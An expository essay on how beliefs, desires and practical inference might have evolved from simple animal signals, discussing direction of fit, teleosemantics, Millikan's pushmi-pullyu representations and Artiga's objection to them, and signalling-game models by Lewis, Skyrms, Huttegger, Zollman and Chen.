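# How beliefs, desires and practical reasoning could have evolved from simple signals

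## What the question is, and the concepts it needs

Philosophers of mind and biologists both ask how animals that respond directly to signals could have given rise to animals that store facts, hold goals and reason from the two together. A chick hears its mother's food call, runs to her and eats. The call both indicates food and summons the chick, and the chick needs nothing more in order to act. A person, by contrast, may read that garden snails are hermaphrodites, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and have no use for the fact for years. A person may also want to square the circle without having any idea how to do it.

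What steps could have turned the chick's kind of control into the person's? The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) pointed out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a representation of pure fact is useless until it combines with a representation of a goal, and vice versa. An animal therefore needs some capacity for inference before it can benefit from either. This makes the transition hard to explain, because representations of fact, representations of goals and inference seem to be useful only together. Natural selection works by small changes, most of which have to benefit the animal when they appear.

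### Two directions of fit

Philosophers usually explain the difference between facts and goals with a story that Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could end up identical. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is "in the man's performance", as Anscombe puts it (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*), and he should change what is in the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match, the record is wrong and the detective should change it. Millikan retells the story with a single grocery list that can serve either as a shopping list or as an inventory. Which one it is depends on how people use it, not on the marks on the paper.

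This difference is called *direction of fit*. Beliefs, like inventories, should fit the world, and Millikan calls such representations *descriptive*. The world should come to fit desires and shopping lists, which she calls *directive*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied.

Much here depends on the word "should", which the philosopher Michael Smith tried in 1994 to replace with something more like a causal test. Roughly, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that it is not dry, while a desire that it be dry tends to survive that perception and move its owner to try to make it dry.

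Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's test fails. A driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes the road is dry, because experienced drivers discount such appearances. One could repair the test by requiring that the driver *believe* what the perception presents, but then the definition of belief would rely on the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather football fan, Sue, whose wish for her team to win disappears as soon as the team starts losing. By Smith's test, her wish looks like a belief. These seem to be good objections to defining beliefs and desires by what they tend to do, but they leave open the option of defining them by what they are for.

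### Functions, and how a representation can be false

Millikan takes that route, using a notion of purpose drawn from biology. The *proper function* of a type of thing is, roughly, what earlier things of that type did that helps explain why new ones are still produced. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts.

A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, even most of the time. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex. People blink when any object comes too close to the eye, and there may be many useless blinks for each one that keeps something out. Keeping things out is still the reflex's function, because the rare useful blinks kept the reflex in the species.

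*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain what a representation is about by appeal to the functions of the systems that make and use it. Its main attraction is that it allows for error, which is difficult to do. If a mental state simply represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If foxes can cause Joan's state, then on this simple causal theory the state means "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake.

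David Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains what a state represents by how its user responds to it, rather than by what causes it. Vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is near, so the call that prompts it means "eagle", whatever prompted the caller. On his account, if a system has the purpose of achieving some end E and responds to a representation R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C under which B brings about E.

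Papineau then supposes, without claiming this of real vervets, that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of eagle calls. The calls' meaning stays the same. Selection could preserve a signal that is so often false. Let *c* be the fitness lost by a needless glance upward, *L* the fitness lost by ignoring a real eagle, and *p* the probability that a given call goes with a real eagle. Looking up is better on average than ignoring the call whenever *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, this holds as soon as *p* rises above about one in a thousand, so a call that is false 99 times in 100 would still be well worth heeding. All the benefit of heeding it comes from the occasions when there is an eagle.

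Millikan uses functions to define both directions of fit. A representation is directive if its proper function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. A representation is descriptive if what it represents has to be the case for its users, guided by it in the normal way, to perform their own functions. These definitions do not mention tendencies, so the driver and the football fan are much less of a problem. Sue's wish can count as a desire, even if it fades quickly, because of the function of the system that produced it.

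Millikan argues that a belief can have a biological function even if nobody has held it before. The belief that persimmons cure mumps did not help anyone's ancestors survive, but it gets a function from the mechanisms that form and use beliefs. She compares this to a chameleon's skin. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that matches the skin to the background because the match hides the animal. A particular pattern on a particular leaf may be new, but it still has the function of hiding the chameleon, which it gets from the mechanism. Some teleosemanticists also allow that learning or cultural copying can give things functions, as natural selection does.

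All of this rests on a historical theory of function, which some philosophers of biology reject. On the rival systemic view, a part's function is what it contributes to how the whole system works. Some who hold this view argue that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction. If they are right, teleosemantics loses its explanation of error.

### Belief, desire and practical inference

A *belief*, as philosophers use the word, is the state of taking something to be the case. It need not be conscious, serious or uncertain; most people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of *desire* is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This definition is too broad. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain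 way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, though he does not want the fault. Millikan and Papineau say instead that desires have the *function* of producing their own satisfaction. This excludes the tennis case, because causing double faults is not part of the function of a belief about serving.

Functions also explain how a desire can be hopeless. Perhaps most desires are never fulfilled, and some, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be. Millikan claims only that desires lead to their own fulfilment when things go in the ideal way that explains why creatures have systems for making and using desires.

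*Practical inference* is the process that combines a representation of facts with a representation of a goal to decide what to do. In Millikan's example, a woman goes to the hall closet because she believes there is an umbrella in it and wants to keep off the rain. She needs both the belief and the desire, since she could know where the umbrella was but like getting wet, or want to stay dry but have no idea where to find an umbrella. More generally, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who desires P and believes that doing Q will bring P about will do Q, all else being equal.

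The same belief can also help the woman work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, even when no rain is expected. For either purpose, the belief works as it should only if there is an umbrella in the closet, which is what makes it descriptive on Millikan's account. A stored belief of this kind can also serve purposes that its owner has not yet thought of.

*Practical Reasoning and Inference* treats reasoning in general as a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause a new one, and allows that people can follow a rule without knowing explicitly what it is. So an animal might be capable of practical inference even if it can't state anything like a syllogism.

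*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to assent and feel surprise, as though it were true. On this view, beliefs are not items stored in the head, and what goes on inside matters only because it supports these dispositions. The view has difficulty with beliefs that seem to make no difference to action. An American who never leaves home may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, but it is hard to name anything she does differently as a result. For dispositionalists, the evolutionary question becomes how behaviour grew so flexible that observers need two kinds of state, beliefs and desires, to explain it.

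Having beliefs and desires is also different from ascribing them, and only having them is at issue here. A creature could believe that there is water behind a hill without having any concept of belief or any idea that other creatures believe things. People are quick to ascribe beliefs and desires. Millikan (1997), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, observes that when people credit an animal with a plan, they may be wrong that it has purposes at all, wrong that it has cognitions, or wrong only that its cognitions are like human ones. People can also be skilled at ascribing these states without knowing what the states are, just as they recognised water long before anyone knew its chemistry. Someone who remarks that Mavis knows it is Tuesday need not be thinking about the functions of anything in Mavis's head.

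### A signalling game with no understanding in it

An account that begins with signals should also explain signals, without assuming a sender who means something or a receiver who understands. The standard model is the *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and gives a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. For example, the states could be an eagle and a snake, and the acts could be looking up and looking down. Both players get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

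Two codes give a perfect score. Lewis called them signalling systems.

| | Eagle | Snake | Receiver's response to A | Receiver's response to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | sender gives A | sender gives B | look up | look down |
| Code 2 | sender gives B | sender gives A | look down | look up |

Nothing about A or B favours one code over the other. The players could also get stuck choosing at random, with the sender ignoring the state and the receiver ignoring the signal. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues call this babbling in *Learning to signal*. The players then succeed half the time, and neither can do better unless the other also changes.

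Selection can nevertheless find a code. Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, considers a large population of senders and another of receivers, in which every individual follows its half of code 1 or its half of code 2. Let *p* be the share of senders on code 1 and *q* the share of receivers on code 1. A code 1 sender succeeds exactly when it meets a code 1 receiver, so its average payoff is *q*, and a code 2 sender's is 1 − *q*. In the *replicator dynamics*, a simple model of selection, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its present share times its advantage over the population average. For the senders this comes to

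d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

and the receivers' equation is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. So if more than half of the receivers are on code 1, code 1 spreads among the senders, and once more than half of the senders are on it, it spreads among the receivers. A population can in principle balance at half and half, or sit in a corner where all the senders use one code, all the receivers use the other and every act is wrong. Any small disturbance upsets these arrangements. Almost every starting point leads to one of the two perfect codes.

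Individuals can also learn to signal successfully, and the learning can be very simple. Argiento and colleagues give the sender an urn for each state, containing one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. On every round the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and gives the signal on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn, and if it was wrong, nothing changes. So after one success with an eagle and signal A, the sender's eagle urn holds two A balls and one B ball, and the chance of signal A at the next eagle rises from a half to two thirds.

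Argiento and colleagues proved that under this rule the share of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1, and that the players are equally likely to settle on each code. The players need no plan or theory of each other. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) note in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players need not even know they are playing a communication game.

The guarantee does not extend to games with more states, where Hu and colleagues proved that the same learning rule can settle permanently on a flawed code. With three states and three signals, the players may end up using two signals for one state and the third signal for both of the others, so they succeed only two times in three. The basic game also assumes that the players' interests coincide completely, which real animals cannot count on. Still, the game shows that a signal can acquire a settled use with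 no beliefs, desires or intentions behind it.

It is less clear what kind of message such a signal carries. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calculates how much information a signal carries in a finished two-state code. Before the signal, each state has a probability of one half. After it, one state is certain, which is a gain of log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The same calculation applies to the acts. Signal A in code 1 therefore gives one bit about whether there is an eagle and one bit about whether the receiver will look up. Nothing in this game makes A a statement rather than a command, and theorists have had to build richer games to distinguish the two.

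## Signals that state a fact and direct an act at once

A signal in such a simple game could be a statement, a command or, as Millikan argues, both. She calls a signal with both a descriptive and a directive function a *pushmi-pullyu representation*, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. Her main example is the hen's food call.

### Two contents in one call

Millikan applies her definitions of directive and descriptive representations to the hen's food call and finds that it has both kinds of content. Chicks still respond to the call because it brought earlier chicks to food and so nourished them. If selection has kept the call for that effect alone, the call directs chicks to come and eat. Chicks that run to a calling hen get fed only if there is food where she is, so the call also has the descriptive content that there is food here now.

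The descriptive content is a condition that the chicks need, and the directive content is an effect that the call should have on them. If a hen calls over real food and a passing tractor drowns her out, the description is true but the chicks don't carry out the directive. They can't carry out the directive when the description is false, because they can't come and eat food that isn't there.

Millikan also assumes that the chick does not reason its way to the food by forming a belief that food is there, retrieving a desire to eat and inferring that it should go. Instead, the call makes the chick's movements depend directly on where the food is: "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go". This empirical assumption could turn out to be false, in which case the call would be an ordinary statement and Millikan would need another example.

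Millikan suggests that rabbit thumps, bird songs and vervet monkey alarm calls each state a fact and direct an act at once. Artiga criticises the whole idea in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, but his own examples of simple representations, involving a beaver and a salamander, fit her pattern well.

| Representation | Descriptive content | Directive content |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's food call | there is food here | come here and eat |
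| Honeybee's dance | there is nectar at this distance in this direction | fly there and gather it |
| Beaver's tail slap on the water | danger is approaching | escape |
| Inner state that snake odour sets off in a red-backed salamander | there is a predator around | forage less |
| Frog's fly detector | there is food at this spot | snap at this spot |

The honeybee's dance shows how much information an undivided signal can carry. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight. The waggling part varies with the distance to the nectar, and its angle to the vertical varies with the nectar's direction relative to the sun. Because one rule connects every possible dance with a place, a dance can send bees to a spot that no earlier dance has picked out. Millikan notes evidence that bees keep a mental map of their surroundings and that the dance makes them mark the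 nectar on it. She argues that if bees only ever use such a mark to fly to the nectar, then both the mark and the dance that produces it are pushmi-pullyu representations.

In the frog, sender and receiver are parts of one animal. Cells in the eye respond to small dark things moving across the frog's view, and another system aims and fires the tongue. Frogs also snap at small metal pellets, which has led philosophers to ask whether the signal from the eye means "food" or "food or pellet". In a pond without pellets, the frog would snap at the same things under either meaning, so selection might seem unable to favour one over the other. On Millikan's approach, the signal means "food", because only food explains how snapping kept earlier frogs alive. The directive content is less puzzling, since the signal sends the tongue to the same place on either reading.

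A related difficulty is how much to include in the descriptive content. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, argues that a theory gives implausible contents if it is based only on what receivers need in order to benefit. A chick, for instance, benefits from running to the hen only if there is food there, the food is wholesome and no hawk catches the chick on the way, so such a theory might include all three conditions in the call's content. The usual answer, as Artiga sets it out, is that the content includes only what the *least detailed* explanation of past successes has to mention. A least detailed explanation of how hearts circulate blood, for example, mentions the oxygen supply but not where the oxygen comes from. This restriction probably excludes the condition about the hawk, but it's less clear that it excludes the condition that the food is wholesome.

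Millikan extends the idea beyond signals. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive *affordances*, which are possibilities for action, such as a gap to pass through or a branch to grasp. For Millikan, seeing the layout of a place is both a description of how things are arranged and a directive representation of ways to move among them. She counts it as directive because representing what an animal can do would be pointless unless it sometimes led the animal to do it. She also points to cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when a monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do the same. She finds the same double role in human speech, where "We don't eat peas with our fingers", said to a child, describes what people do and also prescribes it. She thinks human intentions probably work this way too.

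These cases seem to be weaker examples than the hen's call. The call has a specific effect, bringing the chicks running, while an animal may see hundreds of climbable branches and climb none of them.

### Why the undivided form might come first

It would be natural to think of the hen's call as a statement and a command joined together, so that the chick gets something like a belief and a desire in one package. Millikan denies this. If the chick had a belief and a desire, it would have two states, and it could use each of them without the other. What it actually has, on her account, is one state with one use, and the two contents are two facts about how that use works. She concludes that the undivided form is more primitive than either of the pure forms. Her argument has four steps:

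1. A representation of a fact or of a goal is no use to an animal until it combines with one of the other kind.
2. Combining them takes practical inference, so an animal must already be capable of it before it can use either.
3. A pushmi-pullyu representation can guide action without any inference.
4. So pushmi-pullyu representations need less mental machinery, and in that sense they are more primitive.

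The claim about facts looks secure, because an animal gains nothing from registering where water is if nothing in it ever makes water matter.

Millikan's claim about goals is too broad. It holds for goals that leave the means open, such as getting to water from wherever the animal is. But Ward (2026) points out that neuroscientists also ascribe content to motor commands, and a command to contract a muscle can work without combining with any represented fact, because it already specifies what to do. The narrower claim is enough for Millikan's purposes, since a desire is a goal that leaves the means open.

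A more primitive kind of representation also need not have evolved earlier, just as a bicycle needs less machinery than a steam engine but was invented later. Millikan's reason for thinking it did evolve earlier is that organisms often become more complex by turning one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones. If minds followed this pattern, states devoted to facts and states devoted to goals would have developed later, out of states that did both jobs. This is a fairly good reason to expect such a history, but it isn't evidence that any particular lineage had it. Millikan also expects undivided representations to survive in complex animals wherever they still work as well as the specialised kind, so finding them in a species would not show that it lacks beliefs and desires.

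### Primitive content

In *Information and meaning in evolutionary processes* (2004), the philosopher William Harms describes a similar idea, *primitive content*, which is the kind of content that simple signals have. Millikan gives the hen's call two contents, each with its own English sentence. Harms's idea suggests that one could instead say the call has a single content, which comes from the whole rule that leads from food to call to approach. English has no sentence for this content, because an English speaker normally has to choose between stating and ordering. "There is food here" and "come and eat" would then be two partial translations of it.

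Treating a signal as both a statement and a command fits the signalling game well, because nothing in a finished two-state code makes it one rather than the other. According to *Communication and Representation* (2020), Harms pointed out in 2010 that versions of David Lewis's game without rational players are closely related to Millikan's theory of meaning.

Treating the content as single also avoids crediting the chick with a distinction it does not draw. The advantage of Millikan's approach is that it can distinguish a false call, made over bare ground, from a true call that has no effect because the chicks don't hear it. Naming the two functions from the start probably also helps to explain how they later became separate.

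### Artiga's objection

Artiga argues that if simple signals have two contents for Millikan's reasons, then so does every possible representation. He starts from Millikan's general account of representation, which he thinks many other teleosemanticists would accept. On this account, a representation stands between a sender and a receiver. The sender's function is to help the receiver by producing the representation when some state of affairs obtains. The receiver's function is to produce certain effects, and the least detailed explanation of how it has done so in the past has to mention that state of affairs. In the salamander, one mechanism responds to snake odour and another reduces foraging. Foraging less was worthwhile only when a predator was around, so the state that connects the two mechanisms represents a predator.

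The argument then goes as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a sender and a receiver with these functions.
2. So for every representation there is a state of affairs that explains the receiver's past successes, and there are effects that the representation should lead the receiver to produce.
3. A representation describes the state of affairs that explains those successes.
4. A representation directs the effects that it should lead the receiver to produce.
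5. So every representation both describes and directs.

Since the first step is part of a definition of representation, the conclusion holds necessarily, so there could be no pure beliefs or pure desires. Millikan does not accept this. She thinks some human representations are purely descriptive and others purely directive.

Artiga's second conclusion matters more for the evolutionary question. He thinks the pushmi-pullyu idea was attractive mainly because it seemed to explain how purely directive representations arose, by splitting off from earlier states that already had directive content. But if the theory rules out purely directive representations, it can't explain their origin, and a simpler theory on which the hen's call has only descriptive content would do just as well.

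One objection is that beliefs are not tied to any particular response, and several teleosemanticists hold that a state loses its directive content when it stops being devoted to a particular routine. Artiga answers with an imaginary colony of beavers. When these beavers hear a tail slap, some hide, some flee, some attack, some guard the burrow and some stop to think. The slap still means "danger", because danger made all of those responses worthwhile. But working this out requires knowing which responses count. The slap therefore has a definite, though large, set of effects, and by the fourth step it directs them.

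He also argues that limiting the idea to "basic" representations doesn't help unless someone can find an objective property that makes a representation basic and explains why its content would differ in kind. Millikan makes such a property harder to find by counting some sophisticated human sentences as pushmi-pullyu representations.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Millikan's definition requires a representation with directive content to guide its users so that they produce what it represents, as a blueprint shows builders what to build. Not every effect that a representation should have is therefore part of its directive content. A bee dance meets the requirement, since a different dance leads to a different flight. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet has the function of helping to satisfy whatever desires its owner has, but the belief alone doesn't determine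 whether she takes the umbrella, leaves it there or concludes that Susan has returned it. Artiga might insist that the belief directs a very broad set of effects, and he does allow that such content could be less determinate than a salamander's. But every belief would then have a vague directive content of this sort. The bee and the woman would still differ in how specific the directive is, and how that difference evolved would remain to be explained.

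Artiga's argument seems stronger against pure desires. He points out that a receiver can carry out a directive successfully only if some circumstances are in place. For example, the system that produces desires should produce a desire for water when the body is short of water, which is mainly when drinking is beneficial. By the definitions above, this desire describes a shortage of water. That is a strange thing to say about a desire, but the definitions don't obviously exclude it. Someone who wants to allow for purely directive states probably needs to add something to the definitions about how the animal uses them.

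### Telling an undivided signal from a combined one

Artiga leaves open whether teleosemanticists should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or change their theory of content. There is a good case for changing the theory. Undivided representations were posited to explain how many organisms adjust their behaviour to changes in their surroundings without inference, and that ability needs explaining whichever theory of content is right. If Millikan's theory cannot distinguish the chick's case from that of the woman with the umbrella, the theory itself may be inadequate.

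This reply needs a way to recognise an undivided representation without first settling the theory of content. One criterion is what the animal can do with the parts. Suppose a signal carries "there is food by the log" together with "go there and eat". If an animal that receives it can combine the part about food with a separate representation that food attracts rats, and conclude that there will be rats by the log, then it can use the part about food as a premise on its own. For that animal, the signal is a conjunction. It is also a conjunction for an animal that can build the signal's content out of separate parts. An undivided representation may still play a role in inference, but only as a whole.

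By this standard, a chick would have something much more like a belief if it heard the call when full, stayed where it was, and walked straight to the spot two hours later when hungry. It would have kept the information about food and used it later to meet a new need. Ignoring the call when full and coming when hungry is not enough. A trained rat may press a lever at a light only when it is hungry, but hunger only switches that response on and off, and Artiga notes that Millikan still counts the rat's representation of the light as pushmi-pullyu.

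By this criterion some of Millikan's own examples are doubtful. She mentions in a note that a bee does not respond to a dance that points to a place where it has learned there is a large body of water. Biologists dispute this observation. If it is right, the bee seems to compare the location with what it already knows before it flies anywhere, which looks like using the descriptive part alone. The human examples are more doubtful. A child who hears "we don't eat peas with our fingers" can work out that her cousins probably use forks, even without any peas in front of her. The concept seems to fit simple organisms best and to explain much less in people.

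States that take no part in inference may be representations in the full sense or only borderline cases. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that they are full representations, and counts even the activity of single cells in the retina. In a passage that Artiga quotes, Millikan likewise finds pushmi-pullyu signs in the body's chemical messengers, and compares calling them representations to calling zero a number. The history of belief and desire does not depend much on this choice, because a chick that can only run to the call differs from one that can remember where the food was, whatever we call the first chick's internal state.

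Most of Millikan's argument for the priority of undivided representations also withstands Artiga's objection, because it concerns what an animal can do with a representation, not how many contents the representation has. It is still reasonable to hypothesize that undivided representations evolved earlier. But Artiga is right that attributing two contents to early signals does not explain how pure descriptions and pure directives arose. He complains that teleosemanticists give many examples of both but no mechanism that could have separated them.

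## How statements and commands separate in signalling games

Several theorists have used signalling games to look for a mechanism that separates statements from commands. The basic game has none, because each state has exactly one right act. A signal that identifies the state also identifies the right act, so it could equally be a statement or a command. To distinguish the two, a model has to relax this match between states and acts, or give the players something more to do.

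David Lewis noticed the ambiguity in 1969 and suggested asking who deliberates. If the sender just passes on what it sees and the receiver works out what to do, the signal is a statement. If the sender works out what should happen and the receiver just does it, the signal is a command. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. Planer and Godfrey-Smith express the same idea in terms of freedom of choice in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. A signal is a statement if the receiver has more freedom to choose its response than the sender has to choose the signal, and a command if the sender has more.

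Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies Lewis's criterion to California ground squirrels. The squirrels have two alarm calls, one usually given for hawks and the other for ground predators. But they sometimes give the "hawk" call when a ground predator is close, and the "ground predator" call when a hawk is far away. Huttegger suggests that the "hawk" call is a command, since a squirrel that hears it has no time to think, and that the "ground predator" call is a statement, which leaves the hearer to decide what to do. This fits the squirrels' behaviour better than treating the calls as names for predators. The calls could also be read as "danger nearby" and "danger far off", though, in which case both would be statements.

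### Deliberation as a move in the game

In Huttegger's model, the players choose whether to deliberate. He uses "deliberation" to mean any processing of information that leads to an output, so even a cell could deliberate. There are two equally likely states, such as a close predator and a distant one, and a different act is correct in each. In each state, the sender chooses whether to deliberate and which of two signals to send. That gives it four options per state, and so 4 × 4 = 16 strategies. The receiver also has 16, because it chooses whether to deliberate and which of two acts to perform in response to each signal.

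A wrong act earns nothing. When the act is right, the payoff depends on who deliberated, and Huttegger studies a rigid and a lenient version:

| Predator | Who deliberates | Payoff, rigid version | Payoff, lenient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | sender only | 1 | 1 |
| Close | receiver only | 0 | ½ |
| Distant | receiver only | 1 | 1 |
| Distant | sender only | 0 | ½ |
| Either | both or neither | 0 | 0 |

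An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It is *strict* if a player who changes alone always does worse. The rigid version has 54 equilibria in strategies that don't involve chance, and only two are strict. In both, the sender deliberates before signalling a close predator, and the receiver acts on that signal at once. The sender signals a distant predator without deliberating, and the receiver works out what to do. By Lewis's criterion, each code has one command and one statement, and the two codes differ only in which signal is the command. All of Huttegger's simulated populations ended up at one of these two equilibria, about half at each. He also proved that almost every starting population that contains all the strategies will reach one of them.

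The lenient version has 28 equilibria, six of them strict. Two are perfect codes like those in the rigid version, and simulated populations reached each of them about 40% of the time. In the other four, one side always deliberates and the other never does, so the players get 1 in one state and ½ in the other, or ¾ on average. Populations reached each of these four about 5% of the time, and they have only statements if the receivers deliberate and only commands if the senders do.

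The model's main weakness is that its payoffs specify in advance who should deliberate in each state. It shows that selection can find a useful division of labour, but it doesn't explain why the division is useful. The squirrel example suggests that it is useful because deliberation takes time, and Huttegger accepts that a more advanced model should represent such disadvantages explicitly.

Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, objects to the criterion itself and argues that models should distinguish statements from commands by the criteria linguists use to compare clause types across languages. As Chen (2025) explains in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, a field linguist does not identify commands by checking whether the speaker deliberated. Franke also thinks a full model of giving an order would need norms that evolve together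 with meanings. Chen notes that Huttegger had animal signals in mind as well as language, and Franke's criticism has much less force for animal signals, because they have no clause types.

### Two receivers with different jobs

Kevin Zollman made a further objection in 2011, which Chen also recounts. He argued that a pure statement should carry full information about the state but not about the act, and a pure command should carry full information about the act but not about the state. In Huttegger's perfect codes, every signal carries full information about both, so none is a pure statement or a pure command.

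Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers who must act differently. Imagine a lookout and two hunters, one on the left and one on the right. The prey is equally likely to be on either side. The hunter nearer to it should drive it and the other should wait, and all three get 1 if both hunters do the right thing and 0 otherwise. The lookout can give the hunters different signals. (Chen prints the same winning pair of acts for both states, but this is probably a misprint, since the equilibria he describes succeed only if the hunters swap roles when the prey changes sides.)

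Two kinds of code give a perfect score:

| | Prey on the left | Prey on the right | Left hunter | Right hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement code | A to both | B to both | drives at A, waits at B | waits at A, drives at B |
| Command code | A to left hunter, B to right | B to left hunter, A to right | drives at A, waits at B | drives at A, waits at B |

In the statement code, A goes out only when the prey is on the left, so it carries one bit of information about the state. One hunter responds to A by driving and the other by waiting, so on average it carries no information about the act. In the command code, any hunter who gets A drives, so A carries one bit about the act. It carries no information about the state because, wherever the prey is, one of the hunters gets A.

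These figures depend on averaging over the two hunters. The left hunter does the same thing under both codes. When the prey is on the left, he gets A and drives. Like the chick, he has one fixed response to each signal. Zollman's game separates statements from commands in the code as a whole, but it requires no change in how any individual responds. Chen points out another limitation, that each code has only statements or only commands, whereas human languages have both.

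### A receiver with information of its own

Statements and commands can separate for a single receiver only if the receiver has some information that the sender lacks. Suppose there is food on one side of a clearing and water on the other. The sender sees which is where and gives signal A or B. The receiver can't see the food or the water, but it alone knows whether it is hungry or thirsty. Both players get 1 if the receiver goes to what it needs and 0 otherwise. The two layouts are equally likely, and so are hunger and thirst.

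| | Receiver hungry | Receiver thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Food left, water right (sender gives A) | go left | go right |
| Food right, water left (sender gives B) | go right | go left |

A receiver that ignores the signal, or that treats A as an order to go left whatever its need, succeeds half the time. A receiver that uses both the signal and its need succeeds every time. After A, the food is certain to be on the left, so A carries one bit of information about the layout. The chance that the receiver will go left is ½ both before and after the signal, so A carries no information about the act. By Zollman's standard, A is a pure statement. This result does not depend on averaging over several receivers, because there is now only one.

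This separation comes in degrees. If the receiver is hungry nine times in ten, it goes left after nine A signals in ten, and A carries

0.9 log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

about the act. Treating A as a simple order would then work 90% of the time, so there would be less to gain from doing anything more complicated. If the receiver is always hungry, A carries a full bit about the act, and the signal is like the hen's food call again.

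A small change to the example produces a pure command. Suppose the sender knows the receiver's need as well as the layout but still has only two signals, and the receiver responds to the signal alone. The best code uses one signal for "left" and the other for "right". The sender gives the "left" signal when the food is on the left and the receiver is hungry, and also when the food is on the right and the receiver is thirsty. The signal carries one bit of information about the act and none about the layout. In both versions, Lewis's criterion classifies the signal the same way as this measure of information does, because whoever has both pieces of information has to combine them.

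Chen's game has both kinds of signal in one code. To adapt it to the clearing, suppose the food is in a bush, which is also the only cover. When a hawk is overhead, the receiver should go to the bush whether it is hungry or thirsty. The sender sees whether there is a hawk and where the bush is, but the receiver knows only its own need.

| | Receiver hungry | Receiver thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, bush on left | go left | go left |
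| Hawk, bush on right | go right | go right |
| No hawk, bush on left | go left | go right |
| No hawk, bush on right | go right | go left |

Each message has two parts, X or Y followed by 1 or 2, so there are four messages. Each row requires a different pattern of response, so a perfect code needs a different message for each row. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes. In eight of them, each part of the message tracks one feature of the situation. For instance, X could go with a hawk and Y with no hawk, while 1 goes with a bush on the left and 2 with a bush on the right. In the other sixteen, at least one part has no constant meaning. For example, 1 could go with a bush on the left when there is a hawk and with a bush on the right when there isn't.

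Chen interprets the eight orderly codes as marking whether a message is a command or a statement. X1 and Y1 both concern a bush on the left. The receiver can go left as soon as it gets X1, but when it gets Y1 it must also take its need into account. The two messages differ roughly as "close the door" differs from "the door is closed".

Chen ran simulations with the same simple urn learning as in the basic game. Of the runs that ended in one of the 24 perfect codes, about a third ended in one of the eight orderly ones, as expected if learning does not favour orderly codes. The simulations therefore show that a marker for commands can arise, but not that it is likely to.

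One could also say that X simply means "hawk", which would make every message a statement. Chen accepts this interpretation as legitimate, but suggests it would be less attractive if the receiver first had to decide whether to consult its private information.

### Combining partial messages

The receiver in the clearing has to combine a signal with its own need. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) shows that receivers can also learn to combine several signals. One of its games has four states and two senders. One sender sees whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the other sees whether it is odd or even, so neither can identify the state alone. The receiver gets a signal from each and has to choose among four acts. Perfect codes are the only strict equilibria, and a population that comes close enough to one will settle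 on it, though selection isn't certain to bring it that close.

Signals can also help to correct errors. Skyrms considers three senders who each independently mistake the state 10% of the time. If the receiver follows the majority, it errs only when at least two senders are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. In his simulations, majority voting almost always evolved.

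Another of his games resembles the hunger and thirst example. The receiver faces one of two decision problems and signals which one it is. The sender then chooses what to observe and signals back. A hungry animal could in effect ask about food, and a thirsty one about water. Once the sender knows the question, its reply determines what the receiver does, so the reply is again both a statement and a command. In simulations, the exchange evolves very slowly from nothing, but much more easily if the sender already has a code for each kind of observation.

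Freeborn argues that the receiver in standard models of such games does not draw a conclusion from two premises, although it seems to. He illustrates the two-sender game with a professor's clothes. One sender signals "dress" or "suit", the other signals "red" or "blue", and the receiver learns the right act for each of the four outfits. Suppose the second sender starts to use "rouge" in place of "red". A receiver that understood "dress" would still know that a "rouge dress" was a dress. The standard receiver has learned nothing about this combination, because it has a separate urn for each *pair* of signals and none for "rouge" and "dress".

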